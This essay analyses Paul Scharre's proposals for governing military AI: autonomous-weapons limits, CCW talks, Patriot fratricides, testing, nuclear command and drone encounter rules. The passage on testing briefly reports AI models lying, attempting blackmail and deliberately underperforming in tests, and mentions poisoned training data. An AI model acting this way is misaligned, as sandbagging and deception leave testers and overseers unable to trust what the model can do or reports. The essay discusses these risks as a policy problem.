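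The ICRC would forbid any autonomous weapon that reacts to the "presence, proximity or contact" of a person or whose target profile represents a person. It would also restrict autonomous attacks to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. Scharre's second proposal contains no such restriction. Suppose an army uses a civilian bus to move troops in the morning and returns it to its owner at noon. If an autonomous drone attacked the bus that afternoon, a ban on targeting people would not obviously cover the attack, because the target would be a vehicle, even if it was full of schoolchildren. The ICRC's restriction would forbid the attack because a civilian bus is not military by nature.

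The best argument against a ban is that armies may want autonomous drones most of all for killing infantry. Scharre notes that both sides in Ukraine use small drones to attack personnel. An army short of soldiers and holding a trench under jamming would gain a lot from drones that could stop an assault by themselves. If no civilians have been in front of the trench for a year, the risk to them is small, and limits on where and when the drones operate may protect them well enough. A ban might also push the army toward artillery, which can be less precise. People make terrible mistakes as well. Ramos (2026), a former Ranger who fought in Afghanistan, knows how human judgment can fail but still argues for it in *We Shot the Wrong People*.

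The ban would also be difficult to enforce. A drone that targets tanks and one that targets soldiers may differ only in their software, so inspectors who examined a drone before a war might not find a violation.

Surrender seems to me the harder problem for opponents of the ban.

Keeping civilians out of an area does not protect a soldier who has dropped his rifle or is lying wounded. A pilot watching through the camera can decide not to attack, but the drones in the 2024 Ukrainian test apparently had no such check. Castellanos-Jankiewicz quotes their developer as saying, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead". Weak enforcement does not make a ban useless, because investigators can examine wreckage after an attack and soldiers can report illegal orders. But a government willing to lie could probably break the ban for some time.

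### What governments did after the essay

According to SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, the UN General Assembly's First Committee adopted a second resolution on autonomous weapons in late 2024, asking the Secretary-General to arrange consultations. The full Assembly passed it that December by 166 votes to 3, with Belarus, North Korea and Russia against. Like the 2023 resolution, it led to more discussion but no binding rules.

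A CCW expert group in Geneva did the more detailed work and had until the end of 2026 to agree on elements of a possible instrument. Progress was slow. In September 2025 delegates were still debating what "context-appropriate human judgment and control" meant, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details of elements* (2025).

The draft that went into the group's final session contained much of Scharre's first proposal. By the ICRC's account, it prohibited the use of autonomous weapons whose effects people could not anticipate and limit as the law requires, and it set out practical measures for human judgment and control. It did not include his second proposal, a ban on weapons that target people. Negotiators had also removed an earlier provision that restricted targets to objects that are military by nature.

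The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The report describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and lethally engage a target without intervention by a human operator. In EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), Aurel Sari calls the report a significant breakthrough but doubts that the description settles much. An earlier draft required the parts to be "functionally integrated", but the final text only requires them to operate together. In a modern network, one sensor may spot a vehicle, another may confirm what it is, and the closest weapon may fire. Sari warns that, under the final text, equipment that is not itself a weapon could count as part of one and might need a legal review.

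The CCW's review conference in November had to decide what to do with this work. An Irish-led coalition of 50 states, including France and Germany, wanted an expert group to negotiate for 25 days in 2027 and produce a draft protocol, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), which summarises Guardian reporting.

Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the proposal was weakened. The account is detailed but not neutral, because it appeared in a newsletter published by Lex International, an advocacy group that wanted a treaty. A clear majority initially backed negotiations on a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, delegates had put all the proposal's operative parts in square brackets, which mark disputed text. During Friday night, the majority dropped its demand for a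 protocol and offered to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". By 3:30 on Saturday morning, 21 November, "negotiate" had been changed to "elaborate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

States therefore agreed to develop an instrument by 2028 without deciding whether it would be legally binding. ABC News reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that it could also be seen as falling short.

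The United States largely prefers to let each country set its own controls under existing humanitarian law. That law already forbids indiscriminate attacks and attacks on soldiers who surrender, so using a weapon that cannot follow those rules in such attacks is unlawful even without a new treaty. Russia also considers existing law sufficient. In 2023, one of its diplomats said that many delegations prioritized human control but that Russia's priorities were "somewhat different", according to CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*. The head of its delegation in Geneva reportedly said that Moscow had given no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind. Both countries develop such weapons and have an obvious interest in avoiding new restrictions.

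The majority replies that autonomous weapons raise problems that existing law does not settle. The law forbids a commander to attack civilians, but it does not specify how long a drone may search by itself or how much the commander must know about its software. Scharre's minimum standard would address those questions, which seems the best reason for a new rule even if the existing ones are sound.

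The conference confirmed Scharre's low opinion of the CCW but also cast doubt on his alternative. He hoped limited measures would succeed where a total ban could not, yet Russia would not accept even the words "prohibitions and restrictions" in a text that left open whether it would be legally binding. Løvold concludes that states serious about the issue will have to work outside the CCW. Scharre had already suggested pursuing the minimum standard through the General Assembly or a political declaration. Either route could proceed without Russia's consent but could not make Russia comply.

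## Testing, nuclear weapons and encounters between drones

Scharre's other three proposals are mostly about accidents. They would require armies to give up less than a ban on weapons that target people would, so agreement ought to be easier.

### Two Patriot accidents

The US Army's Patriot air and missile defence system shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. On 23 March, its software classified a returning British Tornado jet as a missile that homes in on radars. With very little time to decide, the crew accepted the classification and fired, killing both airmen. On 2 April, another battery's screen showed an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist. As Scharre tells it in *Army of None*, an officer ordered the launchers to "ready", meaning only to prepare them. But the battery was in automatic mode, so the launchers fired as soon as they were ready. The missiles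 hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

In CNAS's *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026), Scharre writes that people were "in the loop" both times but that automation was part of the reason they did not understand how the system worked. "In the loop" overstates the officer's role in the second case, since the officer did not know that the order would launch anything. A rule requiring human approval would have helped little in either case, because the crews had the authority to hold fire but did not understand what the machine was doing.

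More testing might have exposed some of these faults, but rare errors are hard to find in advance. If a system passes 3,000 trials without a failure, its operators can be 95 percent confident only that it fails less often than about once in 1,000 uses. In Iraq, coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties while about 60 Patriot units watched the skies. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later estimated that the units had millions of chances to observe a friendly aircraft. With that many chances, even an error that occurs once in a million observations will probably kill someone.

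### Sharing test methods

Scharre models his proposal for sharing information about tests on the legal weapons review, in which a government's lawyers check whether a new weapon can be used lawfully. The United States tells other countries how it carries out these reviews without releasing the reviews. It could do the same with tests, for example by explaining how it tries to fool a drone's software with decoys but not how often the decoys work.

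The obvious objection to the proposal is that rivals would get better weapons. Better testing could also persuade a cautious army to automate sooner, because it makes errors rarer. In the invented payoff tables for the speed race, armies had more reason to automate when errors did less harm. The proposal is safest if armies are going to automate anyway, as Scharre expects.

Large language models make testing harder. Scharre warns that they make up information and tend to give people the answers they want, so an analyst who expects an attack might get only the reports that point to one. An enemy could also corrupt the training data or leave false information where the system will find it, which he compares to laying "cognitive land mines". Testing a system in advance gives little evidence of how it will handle tricks the enemy invents later.

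Models have also lied, tried to blackmail users and deliberately underperformed in test settings. Deliberate underperformance is an especially difficult problem because testers could no longer rely on the results to show what a model can do. Scharre treats such behaviour as a new kind of insider threat, which armies would have to monitor as well as test for. The concern applies much more to general-purpose models that help plan operations than to narrow software that steers a small drone into a tank. But in Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026), Scharre expects militaries to adopt AI agents within a few years for work ranging from logistics to offensive cyberoperations.

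Cyberweapons already show how much safeguards matter once a weapon spreads. The Stuxnet worm, aimed at Iranian centrifuges, reached computers in 150 countries in 2010, but its designers had built in several safeguards, and it caused no collateral damage there. Russia's NotPetya, which had no such safeguards, spread beyond its Ukrainian targets in 2017 and caused $10 billion in damage.

### What became of the testing proposal

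The United States has moved away from the role Scharre proposed for it. In May 2025, Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, cut the department's independent weapons-testing office from 94 people to 46. In his AI strategy of January 2026, he told the department to deploy new commercial models within 30 days of their public release. He listed testing and certification among the processes that could get in the way, and judged moving too slowly a greater risk than imperfect alignment.

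Scharre nonetheless praises the strategy's focus on speed. He blames slow adoption on bureaucracy, purchasing rules and military culture, not ethical worries, and adds that the processes for making sure AI works "will need to catch up". That understates the problem, since the testing office has just lost half its staff. His own account of the Patriot accidents is a better argument for testing. After the second accident, the US military effectively took the system offline for the rest of the invasion, so skipping tests to get a weapon sooner may leave an army afraid to use it.

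Diplomacy has not made up for this. Only four more countries joined the political declaration between March 2024 and late that year, for a total of 58. A separate series of summits on responsible military AI has lost support. At the 2024 summit in Seoul, 61 countries, including the United States but not China, endorsed a non-binding plan. In A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the final document, and neither the United States nor China was among them.

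The United States also changed its position at the United Nations. Klare (2025) reports in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* that it voted for a resolution on military AI in 2024 but against a similar one in November 2025. The 2025 resolution mainly encouraged further work and arranged a three-day exchange of views, but the American delegation objected that it could lead to "a global governance regime" with centralised control over the technology. The United States could still share test methods without such a regime, but a government that sees AI as a race has less reason to do so.

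### Perimeter, Petrov and the value of delay

The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter so that it could retaliate even if a nuclear attack killed its leaders. Former Soviet officials explained it after the Cold War. In Scharre's account, it works like this:

1. Someone activates the system.
2. Automated sensors look for signs of a nuclear attack on Soviet soil.
3. If they detect one, the system checks for a response from the country's leaders.
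4. If there is none, presumably because the leaders are dead, the system transfers launch authority to a relatively junior officer in a secure bunker.

The officer then decides whether to launch, which is why Scharre calls Perimeter "semiautomated". Russian officials said in 2018 that it still worked and that Russia had upgraded it.

There is a serious argument for Perimeter, even though it sounds insane. Leaders warned of incoming missiles may have only minutes to launch their own before those are destroyed. With Perimeter running, they can wait to see whether the warning is real, knowing that retaliation will follow if it is. Automating one step can therefore give people more time at another. The drawback is that the last decision may fall to someone who is cut off from everyone else and has just learned from a machine that the country's leaders are probably dead.

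Nuclear planners face what they call the always/never dilemma. The weapons must always work when a legitimate leader orders their use, and must never go off otherwise. Perimeter helps meet the "always" requirement. The best-known argument for requiring human judgment before a launch comes from a 1983 incident, which Luisa Rodriguez retells in the introduction to her 80,000 Hours podcast interview with Scharre.

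Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel, was on duty in a bunker when satellite warnings indicated that the United States had launched one missile and then four more. He doubted that the United States would start a nuclear war with five missiles, and ground radars had not confirmed the launches, so he reported a false alarm. The warnings were false, caused by sunlight reflecting off clouds. Nobody can know whether Petrov prevented a war, because he could not have launched anything himself and his superiors might have had the same doubts. But he considered what a real American attack would probably look like, which the satellites could not measure.

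A rough calculation shows how useful this kind of doubt can be. Suppose that a warning system detects every real attack, that real attacks come on average every 1,000 years, and that false alarms come every 100. In 1,000 years the system will raise about ten false alarms and one real one, so a machine that launched at every alarm would be wrong ten times out of eleven. If an officer dismisses nine in ten false alarms but also, by mistake, one in ten real ones, wrongful launches fall from ten to one and missed retaliations rise from none to 0.1. The numbers are invented, but false alarms will outnumber real attacks wherever nuclear attacks are very rare. A wrongful launch also starts a nuclear war, while retaliation comes too late to save the people attacked. Retaliation is useful because the threat of it deters attacks, and an enemy is unlikely to attack for a one-in-ten chance that no reply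 will come.

Petrov's alarm is weaker evidence against Perimeter than it first appears. The reflected sunlight that caused it could not have set off Perimeter, which needs signs of an attack on the ground as well as silence from the leadership. Scharre's worry about nuclear-armed drones seems more pressing. Russia is developing an autonomous underwater drone of this kind, and a drone on patrol could have an accident or get lost with the weapon on board.

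### Who has promised to keep people in control

In 2022 the United States declared that it would always keep a human in the loop for decisions to use nuclear weapons, and Britain adopted a similar policy. Scharre wanted the two countries to persuade the other nuclear powers to do the same, ideally through an agreement among the five permanent members of the Security Council: the United States, Britain, France, Russia and China.

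The United States, Britain, France and China have now made some form of promise, on paper, to keep humans in control of the use of nuclear weapons, but Russia has not. France joined the United States and Britain in a similar commitment in July 2022, which Scharre does not mention. On 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This was a success for the approach Scharre had recommended in his essay less than nine months earlier.

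The Franco-British promise is stronger than the Biden–Xi one, however. The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), a resolution on nuclear command, quotes both. France and Britain promise human control over "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions". Petrov's job was to inform a decision that others would make, so replacing him with software would be much harder to justify under this wording. A government could replace him and still keep the promise that Biden and Xi made, as long as a leader gave the final order. Russia could probably even accept the Biden–Xi wording without changing Perimeter, since an officer makes the last decision there too.

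The resolution itself goes further, demanding human control and oversight of the whole system of nuclear command, control and communications. It also urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies that say so. The General Assembly adopted it on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. No nuclear-armed state voted in favour. According to the United Nations record, the nine opponents included the United States, Britain, France, Russia, Israel and North Korea. China, India and Pakistan abstained.

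It is odd that the United States, Britain and France voted against a principle they had already accepted. According to RSIS, a graduate school and think tank in Singapore, they said the text ignored the possible benefits of AI for nuclear command. Russia thought it was too early for the Assembly to discuss the matter because the nuclear powers had not yet done so among themselves. The Western objection has some merit, because software that spotted a false alarm sooner would make an accidental war less likely. But RSIS points out that there is little data for training or checking such software. There have been too few real nuclear attacks to learn from, and a system that does well in simulations may fail in a crisis.

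States without nuclear weapons have continued to press for human control over them. At a conference in December 2026, the 75 members of the treaty banning nuclear weapons called for such control, as Zócalo's *Piden 75 países mantener bajo control humano las armas nucleares* reports. The nuclear powers did not attend.

### What Trump and Xi agreed in 2026

Scharre also wanted Washington to raise nuclear control in its AI talks with Beijing. The two governments have continued to discuss AI under Donald Trump, including during his visit to China in May 2026, according to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that in September they agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications.

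After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made the most ambitious claim, that they had agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This covers more than nuclear weapons, but it may not restrict much, because Bessent did not define "major" or "involved". A general could order an offensive and then release a thousand autonomous drones, and a human would still have been involved in launching it. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the understanding will work.

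Vladimir Putin was also in Shenzhen, which offered a chance to bring in Russia, the only permanent member that had made no promise. In a joint statement, Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), the three leaders repeated that nobody can win a nuclear war and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but they did not mention AI. Britain, which Scharre considered the right partner for this effort, was not a party, and neither was France. The dialogue could still take up human control, and Russia can hardly call that premature, since it had asked for the nuclear powers to talk first.

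### A drone that fires back

Scharre's last proposal concerns drones that meet in disputed waters or airspace. He gives two earlier examples involving remotely controlled drones. In June 2019, Iranian air defences shot down an American Global Hawk over the Strait of Hormuz. In March 2023, a Russian fighter interfered with an American MQ-9 Reaper over the Black Sea and made it crash. In both cases, people decided how to respond. In 2019, Trump approved strikes on Iran and then called them off, saying that the expected 150 deaths would be disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft.

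Scharre asks what would have happened if the drone had been autonomous and its programmers had told it to fire back. The Reaper incident shows how hard that instruction would be to write. By the American account, Russian jets dumped fuel on the drone several times before one of them struck its propeller. If the programmers had counted dumped fuel as an attack, the drone would have fired early and perhaps killed a pilot who only meant to harass it. If they had counted only a collision, it would have fired after it was already crippled and had little left to protect. Either way, the other Russian pilots would have seen an American aircraft shoot at one of their own, though no American had decided to fire at that moment.

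The Global Hawk carried no weapons. An armed version that fired back would have struck a missile battery on Iranian territory before Trump had heard about the incident or had second thoughts.

Even without a treaty, a government can forbid its drones to fire in their own defence, since losing a drone costs money but no lives. But a rival who knew this could ram or capture the drones at little risk, and the rule would not work for a drone that protects a crewed ship.

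### Rules of the road

Scharre takes as a model the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed after years of collisions and dangerous manoeuvres between their navies. Ships had to stay well clear of one another and signal their intentions when they operated close together. Crews could not simulate attacks by pointing guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at the other side's ships. Each government had to give notice, normally three to five days ahead, of actions that would endanger ships or aircraft. The two navies also exchanged information about incidents and met every year to review them. Scharre credits the agreement with reducing unplanned incidents.

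The agreement regulated behaviour that the other side could see, without limiting what either navy could own or asking them to reveal when their captains would shoot. Focusing on visible behaviour gives Scharre's last proposal an advantage over a ban on antipersonnel autonomous weapons. A ship's crew will know if a drone flies too close, but under such a ban a forbidden drone and a permitted one may differ only in software.

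Scharre does not say what a version for autonomous drones should contain, but it would have to settle at least a few practical matters:

- how close a drone may come to another country's ships and aircraft
- which actions, such as aiming a targeting radar, it must avoid
- how it answers a warning when no pilot is listening to the radio
- what it does when it loses contact with its base
- whether it may ever fire without a person's approval outside a declared war
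- whom the other side can call, and how quickly that person can recall the drone

The rules on firing would be the hardest to agree on. If China knew that an American drone fired only when an aircraft came within 50 metres, Chinese pilots could harass it from 60 metres away. A government that wanted a pretext could also provoke the drone into shooting first. States therefore have good reason to keep their drones' rules of engagement secret, as they do for human crews. They could still agree on distances and signals, but such an agreement would not cover the instruction to fire back, which worries Scharre most. As a compromise, they might ban firing without human approval in peacetime and keep everything else secret. Neither side could check the other's software, though a single unexplained shot would raise suspicion.

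No government appears to have taken up the idea in this form. The closest thing to it is the US–Chinese channel for AI incidents, which could help the two sides explain an accident before they retaliated. But they would use the channel after a shot had been fired, whereas the 1972 rules were meant to prevent that. The two countries could build on their existing non-binding rules from 2014 for encounters between their ships and aircraft.
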